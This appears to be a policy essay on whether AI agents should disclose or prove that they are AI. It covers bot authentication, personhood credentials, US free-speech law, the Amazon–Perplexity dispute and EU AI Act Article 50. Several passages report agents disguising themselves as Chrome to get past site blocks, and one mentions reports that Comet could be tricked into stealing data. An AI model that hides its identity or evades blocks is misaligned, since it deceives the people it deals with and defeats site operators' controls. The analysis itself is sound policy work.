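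Another group of engineers thinks that signatures reveal too much about honest operators. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that an operator register with a vetting body, which they call an anchor. The anchor might check that the operator is a registered company, or charge it $100. The operator's bot can then prove to any site that an anchor has vetted it without showing which bot it is. A site could limit how often each bot visits but could not single one out, so a large publisher could not block a small newcomer while admitting everybody else. Nor could a site block one badly behaved bot or audit what it had done. Rescorla and Barnes openly accept this drawback, but their system gives up the main benefit of verified identity for anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible. The working group has considered both approaches, and the IETF (2026) agenda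 for its July meeting gave each of them 40 minutes.

### How many agents identify themselves

On 1 September 2026 the working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own document and intends it to become a standard. At the end of 2025, few of the products in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index gave sites any way to verify them, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues compiled the index by choosing thirty products from 95 candidates and recording 45 facts about each. For 16 of the products, they found no clear statement of how the agent treats websites' access rules or CAPTCHAs. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Amazon has threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself.

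The index ends in December 2025, and the tools have spread since then. *Proof-of-Agentness* reports that Cloudflare now runs a "Signed agents" programme for traffic it can authenticate. *web-bot-auth* adds that Google is experimenting with signatures and that Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check them, but it is a guide on a personal blog and therefore weaker evidence.

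Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents, since about one in five popular sites refuse a visitor that uses an AI agent's name. When Chen and colleagues gave their software the name of an invented research bot, only 5.7% of sites refused it. In a comparison with an ordinary person's browser, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the software claimed to be Chrome. An honest agent that cannot prove its identity therefore loses access to some sites that it could regain by lying.

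Proving identity seems to remove most of that penalty. Anthropic's own page-fetching tool, which has a verifiable address, reached most of the pages closed to its unverified copy. Sites blocked the tool on only 2% of the 180 pages in that test, and the tool itself declined to fetch another 14%. But it proved its identity by address rather than by signature, and its software also differed from the copy's, so the test does not show that signatures would get the same access. Chen and colleagues recommend signatures mainly because a small developer could use them to prove its identity without owning a range of addresses.

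A few companies would have great influence over which identities count. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic between websites and their visitors, serve 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested but account for 75% of the refusals. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's blog, says that Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and calls verifiable self-identification by bots "fundamental". Chowdhury reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new sites have blocked AI agents on pages with advertising. Cloudflare also helps to write the identity standard, checks identities, and sets the default terms for the agents it has checked. The standard doesn't require a middleman, since any website can verify a signature, and in Chowdhury's test the whole exchange added less than a thousandth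 of a second to each request. But small sites often use Cloudflare because they don't want to manage their own traffic, and they may well keep its default settings.

### Certifying people instead

A forum that wants only human members could ask people to prove they are human, since agents can decline an invitation to sign. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person without showing which person. South is one of the co-authors. The proposal reverses the approach of the agent identifier, since it leaves agents free to behave as they like and moves the burden of proof from the companies that run agents to everybody else.

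A government office or another trusted institution would issue the credential. It would check that the applicant is a person, perhaps by meeting them or inspecting a passport, and that it has not already given them a credential. The applicant's phone would then store the credential, signed by the issuer, along with a secret number.

When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof* instead of the credential itself. The proof shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about it. The forum learns that this issuer has certified somebody, but the proof would not identify that person even if the forum and the issuer compared their records.

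This leaves the problem of one person opening a thousand accounts. Rescorla and Barnes solve a similar problem for bots with a number called a *nullifier*, and they note that the same cryptography serves for people. In simplified form,

*n = H(s, site, period)*

where *s* is the secret number on the phone, *site* is the forum's web address, *period* is a stretch of time such as a year, and *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The proof also shows that the phone worked out *n* correctly. If the same person tries to open a second account on the forum that year, the phone can only produce the same *n*, and the forum will notice the repeat. On a dating site the address is different, so *n* is different too, and the two sites cannot tell that they have the same member.

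World ID is the main deployed example. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To enrol, a person looks into a camera called an Orb, which photographs their irises. Software converts the iris patterns into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of people who have already enrolled. If none match, the person's phone receives a credential that it can use with zero-knowledge proofs like those described above. The iris scan is meant to stop people from enrolling twice, as a passport check would be in other systems.

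A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that a person is now at the keyboard. Its owner can lend it, sell it or give it to an agent, and the forum would still see a valid proof each time. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, because the borrower could ruin its reputation, though they admit that lending is hard to prevent, just as it is hard to stop an adult from buying alcohol for a minor. The deterrent is weaker for personhood credentials, because their privacy protections keep a bad reputation on one site from following the owner to the next.

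Limiting each credential to one account still makes abuse more expensive. If people would rent out their credentials for £5 each, a spammer who wanted 10,000 forum accounts would have to find 10,000 willing people and pay them £50,000, while 10,000 email addresses might cost almost nothing. That expense would deter many advertisers and vandals, but probably not a government trying to sway an election. The limit also would not stop an ordinary member from letting an agent write all of their posts. A forum that objects only to mass fake accounts may not mind this, but one that promises human conversation would need another safeguard.

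Issuers would gain power over people who need their credentials to take part in life online. An issuer could turn down a political opponent or refuse to renew a credential. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a dishonest issuer could also undermine privacy by using a different key for each user, which would reveal users' identities, and they suggest public checks on the keys to help detect this. Having many competing issuers would reduce the power of each, but it would also make it harder to limit how many accounts a person can open. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person can enrol with all five and open five accounts. Iris codes could reveal the duplicates, but only if the issuers shared them, and that would create the central biometric database that many people fear.

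Some people could not get a credential. An issuer that relies on passports shuts out refugees who have lost their papers and people whose births were never registered. World ID needs no passport, but applicants must be able to reach an Orb and be willing to have their eyes scanned. If a site admits only certified people, those without a credential become false positives, treated as machines. The site could offer them another way in, such as a phone number or a video call, but agents that can obtain a phone number or imitate a face on video could use it too. It could also let them in with limits, as Chan and colleagues suggest for agents without IDs. They might be allowed to read everything but post only a few times a day, which would give an undocumented refugee the same rights as an agent that refuses to say what it is.

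## The case against a general mandate

Some lawyers and civil liberties groups think the law should punish people for using agents to deceive, not for using agents that merely seem human. Suppose an agent with a perfectly human voice books a restaurant table for four, and the party turns up and eats. The host thought a person was calling, but the mistake did her no harm. Now suppose the same agent phones pensioners, claims to be a retired nurse from their town, and sells them vitamins. Those customers pay because of a lie. A law against deceptive selling would cover the vitamin sales but not the restaurant booking, and it would apply equally to a human salesman who told the same lie.

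American law already covers much of this. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had won several lawsuits against companies with predatory robocall practices. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a recent California statute bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under a federal law from 2000, a contract made by software can also bind the person behind it.

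Supporters of a mandate can reply that punishment comes too late for people who never find out. A voter who spends an evening arguing with an agent that poses as a neighbour may never learn what it was, so she will not complain and nobody will investigate. A duty to disclose would warn her at the start. Supporters who believe that people are entitled to know what they are talking to may also argue that the restaurant host did lose something.

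### Poems, jokes and political speech

In 2018 the California senator Robert Hertzberg proposed SB 1001, which would have required bots to identify themselves to people they dealt with online. Fake accounts had berated him over a bail reform bill, according to Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb*. Supporters hoped SB 1001 would curb disinformation and become a national model, as CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018) reported.

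The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill in a letter to Hertzberg, *SB 1001 (B.O.T. Act of 2018)* (2018). EFF granted that election bots and spambots do harm, but pointed out that the bill covered all bots, which often carry the speech of the people who program them. One account posted poetry without identifying itself as a bot. Another drew argumentative people into debating a machine, and a label would have spoiled the joke.

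EFF, a leading opponent of general mandates, accepts some duties to disclose. When Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, EFF welcomed the plan and said that labels make sense in many cases. The legislature then narrowed SB 1001 to bots that sell things or try to influence elections, and EFF called the result "a crucial victory". The dispute is therefore largely about how far duties to disclose should reach.

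Lamo and Calo analyse a general rule requiring any automated account that interacts socially online to say that it is automated. They object that the rule is much broader than the commercial and political harms lawmakers cite to justify it. They also worry that labels would make censorship easier, because a platform or a foreign government could use one setting to filter out every automated account, including those that post poetry.

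These objections depend on whether the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, covers what bots say. Lamo and Calo agree with most scholars that it probably does, partly because it also protects people who want to listen. The law professor Tim Wu would protect machine-made speech that expresses ideas, but not "functional" communications that only help someone complete a task, such as the output of mapping software.

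In the example of the evening out, Wu's distinction separates the review, which expresses an opinion, from the booking call, which mostly completes a task. Buying the ticket is even less like speech, and Lamo and Calo leave ticket-buying software out of their analysis. The free-speech argument is therefore strong against a rule for every bot that writes, but much weaker against one for agents that make bookings and purchases.

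### What courts let governments compel

American courts are wary of laws that compel speech. EFF's letter cites a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that adding compelled words to someone's speech changes its content. Courts more readily accept disclosure requirements for businesses. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court let states require disclosures "reasonably related" to preventing consumer deception. Courts have also upheld rules that require election advertisements to disclose who is behind them.

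Saying "I am an AI" at the start of a sales call fits this exception quite well, because the statement is short and factual and corrects a mistake the customer might well make. An artist who posts a bot's poems isn't selling anything to their readers, so a state would need some other reason to demand a label.

Even businesses have some protection against compelled speech. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that graphic images on cigarette packets went beyond informing smokers and urged them to quit, although another appeals court accepted such warnings the same year. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not require providers of pregnancy-related services to tell patients about abortion. Under these rulings, requiring only a statement that a caller is an AI seems permissible, but requiring a warning that AI callers are untrustworthy might not be.

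A duty to seem artificial would probably be harder to defend than a duty to disclose. A state could present a mandatory robotic voice as a rule about the manner of speech, like a limit on concert volume. But EFF points out that such rules must be narrowly tailored to a significant public interest, and a judge could ask why a one-sentence spoken disclosure would not be enough. Schneier and Raghavan answer that anyone who joins the call late will miss it, which might or might not persuade a court.

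Some supporters of disclosure think careful drafting can meet the constitutional objections. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a reply to EFF's letter, accepts that some versions of the California bill had constitutional flaws but argues that specific revisions could fix them. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests expanding the commercial part of the law and no longer singling out political content. I find the case for careful drafting convincing for agents that sell things, but less convincing for political speech, where fear of bots is greatest and constitutional protection is strongest.

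### Proving that you are not a bot

A disclosure law could also make people lose their anonymity. Suppose an anonymous account criticises a mayor, and the mayor's supporters report it as an unlabelled bot. Its owner is a nurse who writes every post herself. The easiest way for her to prove this is to reveal her name and perhaps show a passport, but she may then lose her job at the city hospital. If she stays silent, she may lose the account. Ryan Calo makes the same point in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*. He and Lamo also note that the proposals they studied gave people no way to prove they were human without revealing who they were.

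The original California bill made this more likely by giving platforms less than 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot and then label or remove it. EFF expected platforms to make mistakes under that deadline, and expected people to exploit the reporting system to silence their opponents.

Even if the nurse had a personhood credential, the mayor's supporters could still claim that an agent writes her posts. It would be better for the government to enforce disclosure against the companies that provide agents, without asking any account holder to prove anything. An inspector could phone a booking service's agent and check whether it announces itself. This would miss people who run their own software, but it would protect the nurse. A disclosure rule therefore threatens anonymity mainly when it is enforced against individual accounts.

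Opponents disagree about what to do instead. Calo and Lamo suggest holding platforms accountable when they do too little about automated speech, but EFF feared such pressure on platforms. The Knight Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* argues that labelling laws would not help platforms find malicious bots any faster, because bots are hard to identify.

### Work that needs a human manner

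Some useful work needs an agent that talks like a person, and some needs an agent that people mistake for one. Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would put only the second kind of work at risk, while requiring them to seem artificial would put both at risk.

| Use of the agent | Effect of a duty to disclose | Effect of a duty to seem artificial |
|---|---|---|
| A manager rehearses dismissing an employee | None, since she knows it is an AI | The rehearsal is less realistic |
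| Simulated customers test a company's phone software | Small, if the notice stays outside the test conversation | The test no longer shows how the software handles ordinary speech |
| An AI voices a character in an audio drama | Small, if the notice is in the credits | The performance suffers |
| An artwork keeps its audience guessing whether a person made it | The work fails | The work fails |
| An agent poses as a confused pensioner to waste a fraudster's time | The fraudster hangs up | The fraudster probably hangs up |
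| A researcher tests whether landlords treat applicants differently by race | The landlords know it is a test | The landlords may guess it is a test |

The last use has a long history. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), written for a court case over shopping agents, describes a study in which Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky used browser automation to send Airbnb hosts inquiries from otherwise identical guests. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Journalists at ProPublica wrote software that imitated an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Neither project needed an AI agent, but agents could run such tests more cheaply. If the software had to announce itself, hosts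 could behave better than usual and a shop could show it different prices.

Lawmakers could respond by writing exceptions into the law. Most people would exempt an agent that wastes a fraudster's time, though such an agent will sometimes target the wrong person. Exempting auditors is harder, because a public register of them would tell companies whom to look out for. A regulator could keep the register confidential, but then journalists would need a government's permission to investigate this way, possibly even when investigating that government.

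A robotic voice would not necessarily ruin everything in the right-hand column. The manager could still rehearse a difficult conversation with an employee who spoke through Schneier and Raghavan's ring modulator. The loss would be greater for an actor's voice or a listener with imperfect hearing. These examples are still a good argument against a general duty to seem artificial, since a notice would protect the manager just as well. They mostly support exceptions to a duty to disclose, rather than its rejection. Honest businesses may also lose some sales and cooperation if they disclose.

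### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself can be easier to turn away. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon is about the name that the browser declares to websites. Perplexity chose not to use that name to signal that an AI agent was active.

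In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba wrote that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the assistant's declared name to do this. Kaba argued that Amazon needs to recognise agents to monitor them, protect customers' data and stop them from making shopping worse. For example, Comet did not offer customers the option to add an item to an existing delivery. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon claims a right to "know and control who is accessing its private servers".

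Perplexity says that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, anyone who may shop on Amazon may also use an agent to shop there. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also called Amazon's demand "bullying" and said Amazon cared more about showing advertisements than about its customers, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025).

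Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district court found the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then lifted it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. He warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using such a tool.

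Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He did not decide whether a government may compel an agent to identify itself. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

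Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). There is no final judgment yet. Amazon had begun to block Meta's assistant Muse the evening before the filing. It says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

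Amazon might have blocked Comet even if it had identified itself. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name OpenAI's ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information. If agents signed their requests, sites could block them more reliably. Sites could also charge agents more than they charge people.

A law that only required every agent to identify itself could cost shoppers money, because it would give large sellers a more dependable way to block comparison tools. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which according to EFF doesn't compare prices with other shops. EFF also cites an estimate by the legal scholar Charles Duan that obstacles to airfare comparison services cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. That figure concerns airlines and predates AI agents, but it shows why a large seller might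 want to keep comparison tools out.

Amazon replies that a shop should have a say in who sells its goods. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. There is also a security argument, because a shop can't shut out a faulty agent that it doesn't recognise. Kaba cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data and that it would follow a link in an obvious scam email. But Smith found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and noted that only one example in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

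Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and also ban companies from refusing them only because they help customers shop elsewhere. A regulator would then have to decide whether each refusal was about security or competition, and a company like Amazon could often cite both. Without a protection like this, the access argument seems to me the strongest practical objection to compulsory identifiers.

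### People mistaken for machines

A man who has lost his speech to illness may type his words and have a synthetic voice read them aloud. If people learn from the law that robotic voices belong to AIs, a restaurant host may hang up on him, and he will find it harder than most callers to clear up the misunderstanding. If his device uses AI to produce a natural voice, perhaps modelled on recordings of his own, a law covering all AI voices would make it sound robotic again.

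Supporters can limit the duty to agents that choose their own words, which would exempt his device. That solves his legal problem, but the host can't tell from the voice that the device is exempt. Requiring a spoken notice would harm him less than requiring a robotic voice, because his device wouldn't give the notice. He would still be under suspicion if people came to distrust any voice that sounded synthetic.

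Software makes similar mistakes. EFF warned in 2018 that a platform that looks for bots by analyzing typing and mouse movements could mistake disabled people who dictate their posts, and people who use privacy tools, for bots. Disabled people may also depend on the agents themselves. A blind customer might use one to navigate a cluttered shopping page, and she would lose that help if the shop refused every agent. EFF fears that the legal theory behind Amazon's case would even let websites forbid screen readers, which read pages aloud.

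Writers face a related danger from AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether an AI wrote something. A duty to label AI text gives teachers and editors a reason to look for unlabelled AI text, and they may be tempted to use a detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university receives 20,000 essays, of which AI wrote 2,000. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will lead to 1,600 correct accusations and 180 false ones. If AI wrote only 200 of the essays, the same detector will lead to 160 correct accusations and 198 false ones, so most of the accused students will be innocent even though the detector is right about 99% of human writing.

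An innocent student can show drafts if she kept them, but she can't easily prove that she had no help. EFF also raised the problem of "centaurs", its term for people and machines working together. If a student writes her own essay and lets an AI tidy the grammar, the result is neither purely human nor purely machine writing. Supporters of a mandate can answer that schools would use detectors even without one, and that watermarks could reduce the guesswork. A law could also forbid penalties based on a detector's score alone. The problems of proof and mixed authorship are good reasons to keep style detectors out of enforcement, but they don't rule out requiring providers to mark what their systems produce.

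The three positions disagree about facts as well as values. The case for disclosure is stronger if people cannot recognise an AI without help and behave differently once they know they are dealing with one. If a notice changes little, supporters of recognisable machines have more reason to demand a robotic manner, while opponents can question whether the law should require a notice at all. Verified identity is more useful if it helps investigators find whoever is responsible, and less useful if it mainly leads to honest agents being refused. All three sides also need to know how many operators would obey, whether websites and watermark detectors could catch the others, and how many innocent people they would wrongly flag.

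## What the EU AI Act requires of agents and what it leaves out

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, whether or not a misunderstanding would do any harm. A restaurant host in Paris is entitled to know that an AI agent is calling to book a table, even if the party shows up as booked. The Act does not limit how human the agent may sound.

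Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 50(2), providers whose systems generate sound, images, video or text must also put a machine-readable mark on the output and make sure that a means of detecting it is available. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

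The duty to inform took effect on 2 August 2026 for every system, including those already on sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, delayed the marking duty until 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market. An agent launched in 2025 that phones restaurants therefore had to identify itself as AI from August, but its synthetic voice could go unmarked until December.

The Act predates the widespread use of agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so much of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026 as the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

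The July text was formally a draft, as the title of the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) shows. The web page for the final text, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was updated on 5 November and offers 23 language versions. It still gives 20 July as the publication date and mentions no change to the rules.

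### Which agents must announce themselves

Article 50(1) applies only to a system that passes four tests:

1. It is an AI system. An out-of-office email or a quick reply that follows fixed rules is not.
2. Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that each side can respond to the other. One exchange is enough, and the AI may start it. A gate that only scans faces does not interact with anyone.
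3. The interaction is direct. The AI itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it, and not through a human go-between.
4. There is a person at the other end, not just another machine.

An agent that phones a restaurant and speaks to the host passes all four. Paragraph 31 of the Guidelines lists bookings, correspondence, contract negotiations and purchases as tasks in which an agent may deal with people other than its user.

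Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will deal with. An agent asked to find a plumber may fill in a form on one firm's website and chat with an employee of the next. The European Commission therefore expects providers to design and instruct such agents to disclose that they are AI wherever they are "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. An employee who answers on behalf of a company counts as a person. This standard leaves some doubt about cases such as a message box on a ticket site, which might lead to software or to a clerk. A cautious provider could have the agent mention that it is an AI in every message it writes, which would take very little effort.

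Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but the Commission reads this exception very narrowly. A provider has to show that an average member of the likely audience, reasonably well informed and observant, would have almost no doubt. It isn't enough that most people have heard of AI agents. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public, including children, elderly people or people with disabilities who may find its nature less obvious. The exception still covers cases such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers, or a character in a single-player video game. An agent that can phone any business is unlikely to qualify.

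### What an agent has to disclose

Under paragraph 31 of the Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second requirement goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies it on the grounds that it should be clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. This is close to what supporters of verified identity want, but a provider could challenge it in court because the guidelines are not binding.

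It is also unclear how precisely the agent must identify its principal. "I'm an AI calling for Anna Novak" would surely be enough, but saying it is phoning for a customer, as Google's caller does, might not be. A restaurant needs a name for the booking, but someone whose agent phones several clinics to compare prices may not want to be named. The Guidelines don't settle whether an agent sent by a concierge firm should name the firm, the client or both.

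Providers can choose how to inform people, but the Commission lists several methods that are not enough on their own:

- a notice found only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a mark that people cannot perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a humanlike image that may mislead
- a general statement that a website uses AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

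For telephone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the beginning. It does not consider distinctive tones sufficient by themselves, so Schneier and Raghavan's ring modulator probably could not replace the statement. A robotic voice counts as evidence that the caller is obviously an AI, but it would rarely be enough for an agent dealing with the general public.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and the Commission applies this to each new person. If the waiter hands the phone to the manager, the agent should notify her too. This partly answers the objection that anyone who joins a call late misses the announcement, although the agent has to detect that someone new is speaking.

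One clear notice per person is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, conversations with vulnerable people, and AI companions to which users may become attached. It also wants agents to identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when asking them to authorise something. If there are too many notices, people may stop noticing them.

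Paragraph 40 adds to the opening notice a duty to answer honestly when someone asks what the system is. The agent must also say that it is an AI without being asked if the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. The agent that phoned Bouchon Racine would have disclosed too late under these rules, because it admitted to being an AI only when Dave Strauss asked, though London is outside the EU.

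An agent may also prove what it is with a credential. The Commission mentions the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which can store attestations of an agent's identity and permissions. But the Commission asks for verifiable disclosure only "to the extent feasible", so a spoken disclosure that nobody can check may still satisfy Article 50(1).

### Clicks, likes, votes and purchases

Much of what an agent does involves no conversation. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argued before Article 50 took effect that the article's labelling duties probably cover these actions too. The article applies to AI outputs, which GovAI thinks plausibly include web requests and browser actions. Labelling them would also serve the law's purpose, because people may mistake synthetic likes and shares for human opinion. It is feasible because the label can be sent with the request as metadata. GovAI adds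 that anyone should be able to verify who created a label and whether someone has tampered with it, because the law requires marking to be robust and reliable.

Under paragraph 63 of the Commission's Guidelines, an agent's action needs a mark if it results in AI-generated text, sound, images or video that people can perceive. An action "not intended to be directly perceived by natural persons" does not need one. The Commission gives web requests and browser actions as examples.

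Suppose a town holds an online poll on closing a street to cars, and a thousand agents vote in it. People see the result, and the council may act on it, but nobody sees the web requests that cast the votes. Because people do not perceive the votes directly, Article 50(2) does not require them to be marked. Nor does it require marks on a thousand likes that make an unpopular product look popular. Even if a court decided that people do perceive a like, providers could point out that the Guidelines exempt very short outputs.

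Article 50(1) probably won't fill this gap. The Commission says an interaction may include AI actions that elicit a human response, so a bot that likes someone's posts to start a conversation might be covered. An agent voting in a poll, however, isn't interacting with anyone in particular. Other laws may still forbid the fraud, but Article 50 doesn't give the council or the voters a way to notice it.

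Under the Commission's reading, a shop cannot use Article 50 to make shopping agents identify themselves in their web requests. A European retailer that objected to an unidentified agent, as Amazon did to Comet, would have to rely on other legal grounds, such as its terms of service. The lack of an identification requirement helps comparison tools but leaves the shop unable to single out a faulty agent.

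The Commission's reading fits the wording of Article 50(2) better, because the article covers synthetic audio, image, video and text content, and a click is hard to describe as any of these. GovAI has the better argument about purpose on likes and votes, since people form beliefs from them. Its argument is weaker for a ticket purchase, which isn't evidence of public opinion. The Court of Justice could still side with GovAI, but until then providers have little legal reason to label their agents' clicks. GovAI also concedes that labels could fail even if every agent used them, for instance if AI came to produce most online content and labels were no longer informative.

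### Other gaps

The two duties have different exceptions, so an agent may have to announce itself without marking its output, or the reverse.

| What the agent does | Must it tell a person? | Must its output carry a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiates with another company's agent | No | No, if no person sees the exchange |
| Drafts an email that an employee reviews and sends | No | Yes, unless it only tidied the employee's own text |
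| Answers a customer's question with one word | Yes | No |
| Writes software for a user | Yes, unless this is obvious to everyone likely to use it | No, because source code is exempt |
| Likes a post or votes in a poll | Usually not | No |
| Works undercover for the police | No, if a law authorises it | No, on the same condition |

The exception for a human go-between may be the easiest to abuse. A company could have one employee approve hundreds of agent-written messages an hour and send them under her name. The Commission anticipates this and says that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty to inform. The employee must properly review the messages and be the customer's main contact. But the Commission's Guidelines don't specify how thoroughly an ordinary customer message must be reviewed, and the customer can't tell whether the review took place.

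The requirements are stricter for published text on matters of public interest. A reviewer with relevant knowledge must at least check the facts, and someone must take editorial responsibility. The exemption no longer applies if an AI then substantively changes the approved text.

Some exceptions protect people whom a broad mandate could harm. For example, a man who lost his speech to illness might type his words into a synthetic voice. The Commission exempts such assistive technology from marking because it does not change the meaning of what he says. It also exempts grammar correction, such as when a student has an AI tidy an essay she wrote herself.

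The duties of deployers do not apply to private users. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media does not have to label it, but the provider of the AI system still has to mark it. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity. The exemption does not cover providers, so an agent sold to private users must still disclose that it is an AI when it phones a restaurant.

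People who build their own agents are harder to classify. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not the models and tools used to build them. The Guidelines give the example of a company that becomes a provider by building an agent for its own use, but they give no such example for a hobbyist who does the same.

The exception for law enforcement also covers other public authorities that investigate crime, if a law authorises the use and includes safeguards. A police hotline that takes reports from the public must still tell callers that they are speaking to an AI. A telephone company's agent that poses as a confused pensioner to waste a fraudster's time does not seem to qualify, because no public authority runs it.

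The Act separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This would cover an experiment on whether people can recognise an AI by its voice, and could cover a purpose-built agent that tests landlords for racial discrimination. The exemption would not apply if a journalist ran the same test with an ordinary commercial agent, because the agent's provider must still make it disclose that it is an AI.

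The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. The Commission makes an exception where that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised and the provider has not put the system on the EU market. But a provider with no office or assets in Europe may be able to ignore the rules in practice. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can inspect business premises only in the EU.

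### The evening out under EU law

Suppose the woman from the earlier example lives in Lyon, and her agent phones a restaurant there. The agent must tell the host at the start that it is an AI and that it is calling for her. Its voice is synthetic audio, so it should also carry a mark. The Commission may excuse an unmarked voice if nobody records the call, marking is not technically feasible, and the host knows the voice is artificial. If an AI answers the restaurant's phone, the agent does not have to announce itself until a person comes on the line.

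The Act requires much less when the agent deals with the ticket site. If the agent fills in an automated form and pays, it has no one to inform, and its clicks don't have to be marked. The duty to inform applies again if the agent writes to a clerk about a refund.

The review is the hardest step to classify. The agent has turned a few of the woman's remarks into a full text, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, so its provider must mark the output. Whether the agent must also tell readers that it is an AI depends on whether posting a review counts as interacting with them. If the restaurant's owner replies and the agent answers, the agent is clearly interacting with the owner. If the agent only posts the review, its provider could argue that there was no interaction.

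The woman has no duty to label the review, because she is a private user. If a concierge firm had its agent post the review for business, the firm would be a deployer, but it would have to label only text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. A claim that the kitchen gave twelve people food poisoning would probably qualify, since the Commission counts public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest, but an opinion about the soup probably wouldn't. Even if the text did qualify, the firm could leave out the label if someone had properly reviewed the text and the firm took editorial responsibility for it.

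### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over providers in two main cases, with some exceptions: when the same company or group of companies develops both the system and its underlying model, and when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Several of the best-known agents come from companies that also make the models, so the AI Office's role may be quite large for agents, although the European Commission describes it as limited.

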